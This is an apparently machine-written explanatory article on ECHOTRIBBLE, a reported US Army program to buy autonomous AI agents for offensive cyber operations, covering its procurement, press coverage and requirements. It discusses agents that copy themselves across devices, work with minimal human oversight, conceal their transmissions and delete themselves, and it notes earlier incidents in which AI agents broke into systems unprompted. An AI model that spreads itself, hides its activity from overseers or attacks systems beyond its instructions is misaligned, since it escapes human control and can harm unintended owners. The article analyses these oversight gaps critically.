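# ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army's program for autonomous AI hacking agents

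## What ECHOTRIBBLE is and how it became public

ECHOTRIBBLE is a US Army program to buy software agents that can move through an adversary's computer networks, find targets, and disable or delete them, with little human oversight. The customer is US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER). The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defense nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia, runs the competition for the software with ARCYBER's technology office, the Army Cyber Technology and Innovation Center (ArCTIC).

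The program is at an early stage. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE, its plan for autonomous AI agents* that, according to CFIC's website, the two centers chose one company's bid on 8 October 2026. CFIC did not name the company, and on 20 October the statement of work and the contract were still to come. Slides from a June event for vendors said a prototype was due about 23 November, some six months after the start of work. A company without a contract in late October would have had trouble meeting that date, and it is unknown whether a prototype now exists.

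Most people first heard of the program on 19 October 2026, when the news site The Intercept published *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). The article described the program using documents that had been sent to potential contractors. Some of the same material was also public on CFIC's website, but several of the most serious statements about ECHOTRIBBLE appear in only one of the two sets of documents.

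### ARCYBER and its hackers

ARCYBER has led the Army's work in computer networks since 2010. Its defensive work includes keeping intruders out of the military's own systems and finding those who get in. It also conducts offensive cyber operations, which use computer networks to try to disrupt, damage or delete an adversary's systems or data. The Army says much less about these. Biddle writes that human soldiers at computers, such as those of the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade, have largely carried them out so far.

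In hacking of this kind, an operator typically directs software on someone else's machine remotely, through a channel that hackers call command and control, or C2. Some steps may run automatically, but the operator reads what comes back, decides what to do next and sends another instruction. ECHOTRIBBLE would shift much of that decision-making to the software. Its official name is the Agentic C2 Framework Tool, according to *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Markovic, 2026). Soldiers also use "command and control" to mean the direction of forces in general, and the name alone does not show which meaning the Army intended.

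ARCYBER was already working on agents for defense and had discussed them publicly. In August 2026 its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described a task force that builds agents to search for intruders in the Pentagon's own network, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. By October one such group, Task Force Lexington, had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, with roles that included network analysts and analytic support, according to Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. Cyber Protection Teams are defensive units. Some of the language in the ECHOTRIBBLE papers would fit a defensive tool equally well, so this earlier work matters when reading them.

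### Agents, worms and air gaps

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) defines agents more narrowly, as autonomous, goal-oriented software that runs on large language models. A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text and code to produce useful text and code.

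A language model by itself only writes text. To make an agent, programmers surround the model with ordinary software, called scaffolding, which supplies tools, memory, instructions and limits. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of available tools, and the model writes out the action it would take next. The scaffolding performs that action and returns the result, which the model uses to write out another action. This loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is complete or the scaffolding stops it. Biddle notes that consumers use such agents to schedule meetings, make purchases and book tickets, and gives Anthropic's Claude as an example of the models behind them.

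ECHOTRIBBLE would probably run on a language model. This is an inference from the word "Agentic" in its official name, since most current agents use a language model to make their decisions.

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another without a person directing each step. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) summarizes a report by The Intercept that compared ECHOTRIBBLE to a worm, saying the software would hop silently from device to device through a foreign network until it found its target. The comparison fits how the software would copy itself, but it fits less well how the software would make decisions. A traditional worm repeats a routine that its author fixed before release, so an analyst who captures one copy can usually work out what the others will do. An agent could respond differently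 to each machine it reached, which makes it more flexible for the Army but harder for anyone, including the Army, to predict.

An air-gapped system is a computer or network that its owners keep physically disconnected from outside networks. Militaries and industrial operators use air gaps to protect their most sensitive equipment. Someone who gets an agent onto such a system cannot watch, correct or recall the agent without a connection, so it has to carry its instructions with it.

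### Three sets of papers

What outsiders know about ECHOTRIBBLE comes from the documents that The Intercept obtained, from CFIC's website and from a federal contracting notice.

Biddle drew on a document that ARCYBER circulated to potential contractors, a question-and-answer paper for the same readers, and a slide presentation. The contractor document describes tools that would find their own way through infrastructure and be capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". The question-and-answer paper describes ECHOTRIBBLE as "primarily focused" on offensive missions and explains that "neutralizing" could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target". ARCYBER showed the slides to vendors at an event on 24 June 2026.

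CFIC published pages for its ECHOTRIBBLE events, a written summary of the June event and the slides from that day. Stanciuc found the contractor document's phrase about "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets" in the event summary as well. On one event page, CFIC wrote that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and listed air-gapped, cloud-based and "contested" systems among the places where it has to work. Markovic found the oversight requirement on the same page, along with a call for the agent to be stealthy and lightweight. The phrase that has caused the most alarm about the program is therefore public wording from the Army's partner and does not depend on any leak.

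The slides are also public. In one example, someone loads the software onto a laptop. It searches the laptop's network, finds an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC, and "produces a replica of itself" to suit each one, according to The Intercept's account as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Stanciuc describes the same example from the copy of the slides on CFIC's site. This example is the best public support for comparing the software to a worm. The codename may also refer to self-replication, since the tribbles in *Star Trek* are small animals that multiply until they overrun a ship, but that is a guess.

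The contracting notice is the oldest of the public papers with a known publication date. Markovic reports that it was posted on 16 July 2026 on SAM.gov, where US government agencies advertise what they want to buy. It was a request to companies for white papers (short written proposals) on a tool that could navigate infrastructure on its own and identify and neutralize threats or targets. The program's central idea was therefore public three months before The Intercept wrote about it.

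The table sorts the main statements by where they appear. "None known" means the press has traced the statement only to The Intercept's documents, though a public copy may exist.

| Statement | Public source | The Intercept's documents |
|---|---|---|
| "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets" | CFIC's event summary | Contractor document |
| "must operate with minimal human oversight" | CFIC's event page | Yes |
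| Able to work on air-gapped and cloud systems | CFIC's event page | Yes |
| Copies itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC | June slides on CFIC's site | The same slides |
| "primarily focused" on offensive missions | None known | Question-and-answer paper |
| "Neutralizing" can include deletion | None known | Question-and-answer paper |
| "Predefined triggers" set what and where to attack | None known | Yes |
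| "Self-Directed Behavior" | None known | Yes |
| Destroys itself when finished and hides its transmissions | None known | Yes |

The most important gap in CFIC's event summary is that it doesn't explicitly say ECHOTRIBBLE is mainly for attack. That statement comes from the question-and-answer paper, which only The Intercept has seen. Someone who read only the summary could take ECHOTRIBBLE for a defensive tool, because defenders also identify and neutralize threats, and ARCYBER's other agents hunt for them inside the Pentagon's network.

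Other public details suggest an offensive purpose, however. Soldiers defending their own network have some use for stealth, since an intruder who notices them may hide or leave. They have much less use for software that must cope with "contested" systems and move on its own across a mix of tablets and computers. Together, these requirements make more sense for a tool that enters someone else's network. The offensive purpose is therefore well supported by several public requirements and by one direct statement that outsiders cannot check. The word "primarily" leaves room for defensive use, which the public papers do not rule out.

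Stealth is a public requirement, but the claims that the agents would erase themselves after the task, report back as little as possible and conceal whatever they did send come only from The Intercept's reading of its documents. There is no particular reason to doubt these claims, since the parts of the report that outsiders can compare with CFIC's website match it closely.

### The coverage after 19 October

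ECHOTRIBBLE drew attention partly because, in the preceding months, AI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and Australian government computers without being told to attack anything. Both Biddle and Markovic discussed the program in the context of those breaches. Biddle also quoted specialists who thought the program was dangerous, including the machine learning professor David Krueger.

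Other outlets picked up the story within two days, and two of their articles added facts. Stanciuc, in The Next Web, reported that the Army and CFIC had already picked a bid. They had done so eleven days before that article, but Bot Mutiny's same-day summary of The Intercept's report doesn't mention it. Stanciuc also distinguished what CFIC had published from what The Intercept had obtained, and said that The Next Web had not seen the unpublished documents. Markovic, in the trade site Help Net Security, added the official name and the SAM.gov notice, and wrote that nobody outside the program knew whether it had produced a working tool.

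The rest of the coverage mostly repeated The Intercept's report. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, published on 20 October, retold the account of wormlike, self-copying agents, adding "allegedly" and "purportedly". On the same day, Abdullahi (2026), in *ECHOTRIBBLE*, presented the program to security professionals as a matter of human oversight, containment and risk to civilian networks. Antipov (2026) covered the story in Russian on 21 October in *Пантагон хочет использовать агентов с искусственным интеллектом против врагов* ("The Pentagon wants to use AI agents against enemies"), stressing that an agent could choose its own route to a target.

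The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence there is. An article that repeats The Intercept does not confirm the question-and-answer paper, and retelling introduces small errors. The original passage on neutralizing refers to disabling a threat "completely or temporarily". Markovic's paraphrase changed "completely" to "permanently", which is a stronger claim because a machine can be completely disabled for just an hour. Markovic also describes CFIC as developing the tool with the Army, although CFIC itself describes a competition that ends in a contract with a company. Tom's Hardware called the documents as a whole "leaked", but anyone could download the slides.

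ARCYBER did not respond to The Intercept's questions. According to Bot Mutiny, these included how the Army would keep the software from causing accidental damage. The unpublished papers therefore remain officially unconfirmed, but CFIC's pages and the SAM.gov notice independently establish that the program exists.

Eubank did speak about AI in general during the same weeks. On the morning of The Intercept's report, Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, quoted the general's view that ARCYBER is constantly refining human oversight of AI. He had made those remarks the week before, too early to be a reply. In August he had been more definite about the agents then working in the Pentagon's network. DefenseScoop reported that he told an audience humans were responsible for all decisions about risk and said, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume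 risk on their own behalf." By then the SAM.gov notice for ECHOTRIBBLE had been online for at least two weeks.

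## How the Army is buying the software

The competition for ECHOTRIBBLE began with the vendor event in Augusta on 24 June 2026, and fifteen weeks later the Army had chosen a bid. CFIC's summary of the event lists 43 attendees from 29 organizations. Stanciuc names four of them: Dakota State University, a public university in South Dakota that teaches and researches cybersecurity; Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, which also supplies AI models; the C5ISR Center, an Army research center for communications, computing and intelligence technology; and the 305th Cyberspace Operations Squadron, an Air Force unit.

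The organizations that attended the event did not necessarily bid. Two of the four belong to the military and probably came as advisers or possible users. Most of the bids also seem to have come from companies that did not attend. Companies submitted 65 white papers, but only 29 organizations attended, so at least 36 papers came from companies that were not there, unless some bidders sent several. The SAM.gov notice of 16 July had opened the competition to companies that missed the event.

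Five of the 65 presented to an assessment team at an online event from 6 to 8 October, and the team picked one on the last day. CFIC says all the companies learned their results on 13 October. It has not named the winner or, as far as the press has reported, the other four.

It is also unclear what information the team had when it chose. Three days of online presentations would leave little time to test five pieces of software on a realistic network, though the Army could have tested them before the event or could plan to do so later. The choice on 8 October is therefore good evidence that the Army liked a proposal, but much weaker evidence that the software works.

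### CFIC and its parent

CFIC is one of several "innovation hubs" of DEFENSEWERX, a nonprofit outside the Army that helps military organizations find technology beyond the usual defense contractors. The best known hub, SOFWERX in Tampa, does similar work for US Special Operations Command. According to the Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center's *Cyber Fusion Innovation Center*, CFIC dates from December 2020 and works with ARCYBER under a Partnership Intermediary Agreement.

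Under an agreement of this kind, a government body uses a nonprofit as a go-between with companies and universities. The nonprofit can hold events, publish a problem in plain language, collect proposals and arrange meetings. This helps small companies that have never sold to the Army and don't know how to begin. ArCTIC, which represents the customer, made the October choice jointly with CFIC, but normally only a government official with specific authority can commit federal money to that choice.

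CFIC's mission has gone beyond defense from the beginning. The Georgia center's description includes helping ARCYBER defend the Pentagon's network and "delivering cyberspace effects", a military phrase that includes offensive operations. CFIC also has ties to the soldiers who might use ECHOTRIBBLE. It helps organize AvengerCon, a yearly conference that DVIDS, the military's media service, traces to a 2016 training event of the 781st Military Intelligence Battalion. That battalion belongs to the 780th Brigade, whose soldiers carry out offensive operations.

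### Other transaction agreements

The press has not reported what kind of contract the winner will get. It will most likely be an "other transaction" agreement, which the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. These agreements typically involve short white papers, a quick round of presentations and a prototype within months, as this program does. An ordinary contract is still possible.

The term "other transaction" comes from a 1958 law in which Congress let NASA enter into contracts, leases, cooperative agreements and "other transactions". Congress later gave similar powers to the Defense Department and a limited number of other agencies. An other transaction is a binding agreement that does not count as a standard procurement contract, so most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying things, does not apply to it.

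The Pentagon's authority for prototypes is in section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code. It can use the authority in any of four situations:

- a "nontraditional" defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part in the project;
- all the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- parties outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
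- a senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify it.

"Nontraditional" means, roughly, that a company has not held a defense contract under the government's full cost accounting rules in the past year. Most AI start-ups would qualify, and some very large technology companies can too.

In an ordinary defense contract, standard clauses set much of the terms, including how the company keeps its books and who owns the resulting data. In an other transaction, the two sides negotiate most of these terms, so the payment arrangements can be unusual. *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026) describes a $100 million agreement under which the Pentagon pays vendors only for costs they eliminate. Losing bidders also have fewer ways to object. The Government Accountability Office, which hears many of the protests over ordinary contracts,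 generally reviews only whether the agency had the right to use an other transaction.

The rule on production matters most for ECHOTRIBBLE. An agency can buy a finished product without another competition if it chose the company competitively to build the prototype and the company completed that prototype successfully. The October selection would probably count as competitive, since about 65 companies took part. If the Army does use an other transaction, three days of presentations may therefore have determined who supplies an operational weapon as well as who builds a prototype. The Army would still have to put the weapon through a separate legal review, whatever type of contract it uses.

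Many prototypes never become tools that soldiers use. In June 2026 Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, complained that industry prototypes had "withered in the so-called valley of death", the gap between a working demonstration and a tool in use. The Alliance for Fort Gordon's *Cyber Innovation Warfare center will pair industry side-by-side with operators* (2026) reports that she said this while presenting a new center at US Cyber Command, which is supposed to close the gap by having companies work next to military operators.

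The public usually learns only basic details about an other transaction. The Pentagon records unclassified agreements in the federal database of contract awards, normally with a company, a date and an amount. When a consortium manages the work, however, the record may name only the consortium's manager. The government can also withhold a company's proposal and confidential technical information from freedom of information requests for five years. The Army does not have to publish the statement of work or the test results, and it would have good reason to withhold them for an offensive tool.

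Secrecy about the company's name is less automatic. A week after The Intercept's article on ECHOTRIBBLE appeared, DefenseScoop named the company behind an other transaction with Special Operations Command in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026). But that prototype is for planning military campaigns, and a company that builds hacking tools and its customer may both be less keen on publicity.

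### A deadline that came before the contract

The June slides give a delivery date of around 23 November and about six months of work, which does not fit the competition's schedule. The work would have had to start in late May, a month before the vendor event, almost two months before the SAM.gov notice, and several months before a company could win in October.

The six months may have started when the Army and CFIC began their own work on the project. The slides may have kept dates from an earlier plan, or the Army may have hoped to choose a company much sooner than it did. The published material does not show which explanation is correct.

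The delivery date depends on which of the two figures the Army kept. If it held to 23 November, the winner had 46 days from selection to delivery, including time to negotiate the contract, so it would have needed a product already close to what the Army wanted. If the Army kept the six months and signed a contract in, say, mid-November, the prototype would be due in mid-May 2027. The later date seems more likely, since the Army presumably allowed six months because it thought the work would take about that long. But some companies already sell AI tools for offensive hacking, so an early version by late November was possible.

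By early December 2026, no news report had named a company or announced a signed contract, a budget or a delivered prototype. The latest confirmed stage is the October selection. Bot Mutiny noted that month that The Intercept's article gave no contract value or vendor. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the program hasn't moved forward, because an award can sit in a federal database for weeks before a reporter notices it, and a classified award would not appear there at all.

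A widely read Gizmodo article, *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* (Pearl, 2026), reported on the evening of 19 October that ECHOTRIBBLE was "still in the whitepaper phase". By CFIC's account, that phase was over, since the team had picked a bid eleven days earlier. The article mentions the 65 white papers and the five presentations, and links to the CFIC page that Stanciuc cited the next day for the selection. Pearl may have missed the result, or CFIC may have added it to the page overnight. The article also calls the customer "Army Central Command", which would be a different part of the Army, responsible for operations in the Middle East.

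Pearl was right to be cautious about whether the Army had got a working tool out of the project. The same article connects ECHOTRIBBLE to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 promise to "unleash experimentation, eliminate bureaucratic barriers" in military AI. Hegseth was speaking about AI in general, not hacking, but a purchase that goes from first event to chosen bid in fifteen weeks fits that promise.

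### Other AI hacking tools the military has bought

The US military sought to buy AI for offensive hacking before ECHOTRIBBLE. The best documented earlier case is Twenty, a start-up in Arlington, Virginia. Former military hackers and security specialists founded it in 2024. It also writes its name as XX, after the Double-Cross System, a British counter-espionage operation in the Second World War.

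*US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (Bloomberg Government, November 2025) reported that the company Twenty had signed contracts that summer worth up to $12.6 million. It said the company aimed to help military hackers automate and speed up breaking into targeted networks. *The Pentagon is spending millions of dollars on AI Hackers* (Griffin, 2026) cites federal contracting records for a single contract of up to $12.6 million with US Cyber Command, the joint command above ARCYBER, and a $240,000 research contract with the Navy. Red Hot Cyber gives the same two figures. The accounts differ on whether the $12.6 million covers one contract or several, but either way it is a ceiling, and the government may spend much less.

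In June 2026, Twenty raised $100 million from investors at a valuation of $1 billion. Its chief executive, Joseph Lin, was open about its purpose, saying "We were founded to industrialize cyber warfare". But the company gave little away about its contracts, telling the press that it had some with the military and intelligence agencies but declining to give details, according to The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn* (2026). Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026) reported that Lin said the money would go into research and development and the company's existing plans.

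The investment is about eight times the largest sum known from Twenty's government contracts. Private money can therefore pay for much of the work of developing such tools before the military buys them, and the price of a contract may be a poor measure of how advanced the software is. This would also apply to ECHOTRIBBLE if a privately funded company wins.

Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, a competitor of Twenty. Cathedral raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*). It builds offensive and defensive AI tools for the US military, but there is no confirmed figure for its contracts. No public evidence connects either company to the ECHOTRIBBLE competition.

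Published budgets give little indication of what the Army will pay. For fiscal year 2026, Cyber Command requested $5 million for Artificial Intelligence for Cyberspace Operations, out of a research budget of $1.3 billion, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Inside Cybercom's AI Playbook*. Twenty's contracts alone could cost more than twice that $5 million, and the company signed them before the fiscal year began. The military must therefore also pay for AI hacking tools from other parts of its budget.

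The Army has been more forthcoming about a defensive purchase made at almost the same time. In August, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) described Project Griffin, which is intended to produce agents that take in data from the Army's network sensors and act automatically against intruders. The Army planned a short open call for proposals, and an official told AFCEA, a military technology association, that the Army did not want the call to stay open for months. The Army's choice of Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services company, was public by 28 October (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

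Suppliers were chosen for Griffin and ECHOTRIBBLE within the same month, but only Griffin's have been named. Timing may explain some of the difference, because agencies often wait for a signed contract before they announce a winner. If the Army signs the ECHOTRIBBLE contract and still doesn't name the supplier, the program's offensive purpose would be the more likely reason.

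## What the documents ask the software to do

The company that won the October competition will have to build software that meets a short list of requirements, part of which CFIC has published. In Antipov's reading, the Army wants a modular agent that can explore digital infrastructure by itself, notice changes around it, find anomalies, and neutralize the threats or targets that its operators specify. "Modular" usually means that engineers can replace one part of a program without rebuilding the rest, so the Army could, for example, change the AI model or add support for a new kind of device. On its pages, CFIC also calls for an agent that is stealthy and lightweight, needs minimal human oversight, and works on cloud systems, air-gapped systems, and contested systems, where an opponent is actively interfering.

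The June slides also ask the software to copy itself. The papers that only The Intercept has seen also call for "predefined triggers" and "Self-Directed Behavior", and ask the software to send the Army as few reports as possible, conceal any it does send, and delete itself at the end.

The requirements have a natural order, from the operators' first instructions to the deletion of the last copy, though no known paper describes a whole mission.

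### The triggers and the first machine

A mission would begin with triggers. According to Bot Mutiny, the Army will be able to program the agents with initial triggers that determine what and where to attack. In Antipov's account, operators set the conditions after launch, and the conditions also determine when the agent acts. A time condition is plausible. But the words "initial" and "predefined" suggest that operators set the triggers before they release the software, and an agent on an air-gapped machine could not receive new ones later.

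The known papers don't define what a trigger can contain. It might match one computer or every computer that runs a certain program. A narrow trigger would rarely match the wrong machine, but it would fail if the adversary replaced the computer. A broad trigger would still work after the replacement, but it might also match machines that belong to someone else. Antipov lists an overly broad trigger among the ways the software could affect systems that its operators didn't mean to attack.

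Hackers used such triggers long before AI agents. Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers found in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It copied itself to many computers but ran its damaging code only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Its developers had written both the condition and everything the worm would do when it found a match, whereas ECHOTRIBBLE's operators would set the condition and leave much of the rest to the software.

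The Army's example starts after someone has uploaded ECHOTRIBBLE to a laptop. It's unclear from the reported material whose laptop it is or how the uploader got access to it. Military hackers often gain access with one tool and then bring in another, so ECHOTRIBBLE may not have to break into the first machine.

Accounts also differ on the requirement about air-gapped systems. Bot Mutiny's summary describes the software as reaching targets on such systems, which could suggest that it crosses the air gap by itself. Antipov takes the public requirement to mean only that the agent must work inside an isolated network after someone delivers it there. CFIC's wording, as Stanciuc quotes it, supports Antipov's reading. It requires the tool to work in "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems", which is different from getting into them.

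### An iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC

Once on the laptop, the software "identifies other potential targets" on the same network. In the Army's example, these are an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC. The software makes a copy of itself for each.

It needs separate versions because the three devices run different operating systems. A Windows program normally won't run on an Apple desktop, and an Apple desktop program normally won't run on an iPad. The iPad is probably the hardest of the three, since Apple generally lets iPads run only software it has approved and isolates each app from the others.

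The slide describes the replica as "tailored specifically" for these devices. This could mean that the software carries several ready-made versions and picks the one that fits, or that an AI model writes a new version after examining the device.

A conventional worm can carry ready-made versions of itself for different kinds of machine. The Morris worm, which disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet in 1988, carried versions for two kinds and tried them until one worked. Robert Morris, who wrote the worm, also gave every copy the same rule for how often to install itself on a computer that already had one. He set the rate too high, and copies piled up until the computers were too slow to use.

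The reported wording fits two designs. If ECHOTRIBBLE carries ready-made versions, Army testers can examine each one before release, and the result would be something like a worm whose route an AI model chooses. If a model writes the versions during the mission, each device would run software that no person had examined. Copies might also differ in ways that matter later, including whether they delete themselves properly. Which design is meant may be the most important technical question the papers leave open, apart from whether current agents could write such versions reliably.

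In the example as the press has reported it, the software makes a copy of itself for every device it finds. The example includes no step for checking who owns a device or deciding to leave one alone, although an iPad on an office network may well be personally owned. ARCYBER may have left out such a check to keep the slide simple. Because the example is hypothetical and meant for vendors, it is good evidence that the Army wants self-replication but weak evidence about the limits on it.

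### Moving on and recognizing a target

After copying itself, the software would continue through the network until it found its target. The Intercept's report describes this as hopping from device to device, which suggests that the software leaves each device behind, but the slide's word "replica" suggests that the original stays where it is. A program that deletes its old copy with each move occupies one device at a time, while one that leaves its copies running occupies a growing number.

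It is also unclear whether the copies would exchange information. If they did not, a copy would keep searching after another had found the target.

The main requirement for recognizing a target is "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". The repetition looks like careless drafting, but it allows two readings. Operators may identify the target in advance, so that the software only has to locate it, or the software may identify targets itself and then neutralize them. The triggers support the first reading, since operators use them to set what the agent attacks.

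"Threats/targets" is also ambiguous. In computer security, a threat is usually an intruder or a malicious program, often on one's own network, while in military use a target is something a commander has decided to attack. The slash leaves it unclear whether ARCYBER meant one thing or two. The slides then call the iPad and the other devices "potential targets", although the software's next step there is to copy itself and not necessarily to disable anything. ECHOTRIBBLE's "targets" may therefore include machines it passes through as well as machines it attacks.

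"Self-Directed Behavior" could mean that the software chooses only its own route, or that it also chooses the method it uses on each machine, or even the target. Antipov takes it to mean a program that makes some of the decisions itself after operators have set the conditions. This fairly modest interpretation is the most natural reading of the papers taken together. But the press has quoted only the phrase, without any definition, and Bot Mutiny says the Army "will be able to" set triggers, which does not necessarily mean that every mission must have them.

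### What "neutralize" covers

The question-and-answer paper gives the only known definition of "neutralizing", which includes disabling a threat completely or temporarily and "deleting the threat from the target".

Read literally, this describes software that deletes a threat from a target computer, though most of the coverage treats it as a description of attacks on computers themselves. Antivirus programs do much the same when they remove malicious software from a laptop. In an offensive mission, the threat might be a program or a set of files that an adversary keeps on a server for use against US forces. The software could delete it and leave the server running.

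This reading is uncertain because the sentence is an answer to vendors, not a legal definition, and may use "threat" and "target" loosely, as the slash in the other phrase suggests. The list also begins with "could include", so other effects are possible. Still, the wording does not establish that ECHOTRIBBLE would normally destroy whole computers.

In the Army's general vocabulary, neutralizing an enemy force or its equipment means making it unable to interfere with a particular operation, though it may survive. US joint doctrine for cyberspace has more exact terms. Disrupting a target means denying its use completely for a limited time, while destroying it means denying its use completely and beyond repair. A vendor who knew these terms would have trouble interpreting "completely or temporarily", because a disruption is both complete and temporary.

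Temporarily shutting down a computer by mistake does limited harm because the owner can usually restart it, but deleted data may be gone for good if the owner has no backup. No known paper specifies whether the operator would choose the effect before the mission or the software would choose it when it reaches the target. There is also no known requirement for the software to try a reversible effect first.

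### Reporting back and deleting itself

The press has reported nothing about how the software would communicate, except that it must send few transmissions and conceal them. The Army might want a single message at the end, or one before the software neutralizes anything, which would give a person a chance to refuse. It is also unknown whether the software's messages would list the machines that hold copies, or whether operators could send anything back.

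On an air-gapped network, operators would have to infer the result from other evidence, such as a radar that stopped transmitting.

Bot Mutiny says the agents would effectively self-destruct after completing their task, ideally without the target noticing. "Ideally" suggests that secrecy at this stage is preferred but not strictly required. A larger problem is that an agent that never finds its target would never complete its task, so it would never trigger its own deletion. Stuxnet's developers dealt with a similar problem by giving the worm a date after which it would stop spreading. ECHOTRIBBLE may also have a time limit, but no known paper includes one.

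Deletion could mean that the software erases only its own files, or that it also reverses its changes to the machine and removes the records of its activity. Even a program that erases itself completely from a running computer may survive in a backup and return when the owner restores the machine weeks later. If something has gone wrong, deletion also removes much of the evidence the Army would need to find the cause.

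### Whether the public wording fits a defensive tool

Most of CFIC's written requirements would fit a defensive tool. Defenders routinely look for changes and anomalies on their networks, because unusual activity may indicate an intruder. Even the stranger requirements have defensive uses. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, from CSIAC, a Pentagon information center on cybersecurity, argues that connected devices on the battlefield are multiplying faster than the supply of experts, and that autonomous agents will become necessary to defend them. An agent protecting an army vehicle's computer might lose contact with its operators and might need to hide from the intruder it was looking for. It would then have to be lightweight, stealthy and able to work on a contested system with little oversight, as CFIC requires.

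Self-replication is much harder to explain as a defensive feature. Defenders control their own machines and can install software on all of them centrally. DefenseScoop reported that IRON, a planned program for defensive agents, would respond to intruders through existing security tools, such as Microsoft's Defender antivirus. Sok, a speaker quoted in the same article, warned that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would make matters worse because an adversary could attack them. Software that must build its own version for each device it finds is most useful to someone who doesn't control those devices. This makes the laptop example the strongest public sign that ECHOTRIBBLE is an offensive tool.

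The official name, Agentic C2 Framework Tool, also suggests this. People who test computer security by attacking it commonly use "C2 framework" to mean software that directs programs on other people's machines. *Introducing Faction*, a page from the security conference TROOPERS about one such framework, describes it as handling the interactions between operators and agents. An "agent" here is the program on the other machine that follows the operator's instructions, a meaning older than "AI agent". "Agentic" in the tool's name presumably refers to AI.

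But red teams, who attack an organization with its permission, also use C2 frameworks. *Beaconator C2 Framework* (Woods, 2025) presents one that they use to imitate adversaries and then report what the organization's security products missed. The term "C2 framework" is therefore better evidence of ECHOTRIBBLE's methods than of its purpose.

If The Intercept quoted the question-and-answer paper accurately, the software's main purpose is offensive. The paper does not show which networks the Army would target, whether it would use the software outside a war, or what the defensive missions would be.

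On paper, the Army has asked for more autonomy in ECHOTRIBBLE, which targets other people's networks, than in Project Griffin, which it is buying to defend its own. CFIC's page requires minimal oversight for ECHOTRIBBLE from the beginning. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told AFCEA that Griffin's agents would respond together with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future even autonomously", and mentioned unresolved policy and legal questions.

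### Requirements that conflict

Several of the requirements are difficult to meet together, most obviously lightweight software and capable AI. A language model consists mainly of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Even a small model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. Sending it to the iPad, the Apple desktop and the PC would move more than 10 gigabytes across the network, which an alert defender might notice. A much smaller model would be easier to hide but probably worse at the job.

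The developers could instead keep the model on one machine and have it direct simple programs on the others. This would fit the official name well, because the model would replace the human operator in an otherwise ordinary C2 framework. The programs could be very light, but they would need a connection to the model, and the traffic would give defenders something else to detect. On an air-gapped network, the model would have to be inside too, so it would need to be one that can run on a disconnected machine.

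Stealth conflicts with reporting because a defender may detect any message that leaves the network. If the software sends fewer messages, it is harder to find, but its operators learn less about where it has gone. Missing reports matter less for the intended target, because intelligence officers may already be watching it and could see that it has stopped working. They have little reason to be watching a machine that the software entered by mistake.

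Replication conflicts with complete removal partly because each new copy is another that could fail to delete itself. Suppose the copy on the laptop makes three copies, each of those makes three more, and each of the new ones does the same. There are then 40 copies, including the one on the laptop. If each has a 99% chance of deleting itself, independently of the others, the chance that at least one remains is about one in three. Failures would probably not be independent, however. A flaw in the iPad version, for instance, might leave every iPad copy in place while the others disappeared. If failures were linked in this way, a complete cleanup would be more likely than calculated here, but a failed one would leave more copies behind.

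Developers can ease this conflict by limiting the number of copies or having the software remove each old copy as it moves. But either method leaves fewer copies, so the software searches more slowly, and a single restart or alert defender is more likely to end the mission.

### What no known document specifies

The reported requirements are mostly about what the software should be able to do. There is very little about how well it must do it or when it must stop. No known document specifies:

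- how often the software may neutralize the wrong system, or how certain it must be before it acts;
- how operators could recall or stop it after release;
- a limit on the number of copies, the networks they may enter or the time they may run;
- a list of systems that it must never enter or damage;
- what it should do if it loses contact, cannot find its target or receives conflicting information;
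- what records it must keep so that the Army can review a mission afterward;
- the tests that it must pass before anyone uses it.

An error rate would be especially useful because it would show how much testing the Army expected. To show with 95% confidence that the software attacks the wrong system in fewer than one mission in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive test missions without that error. They would also need test networks that resembled the real ones, but the Army may know little about an adversary's network before the software enters it.

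The Army may have no accepted standard to cite. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that the technical robustness and governance needed to adopt such agents responsibly remain underdeveloped. They are describing the field, not ECHOTRIBBLE.

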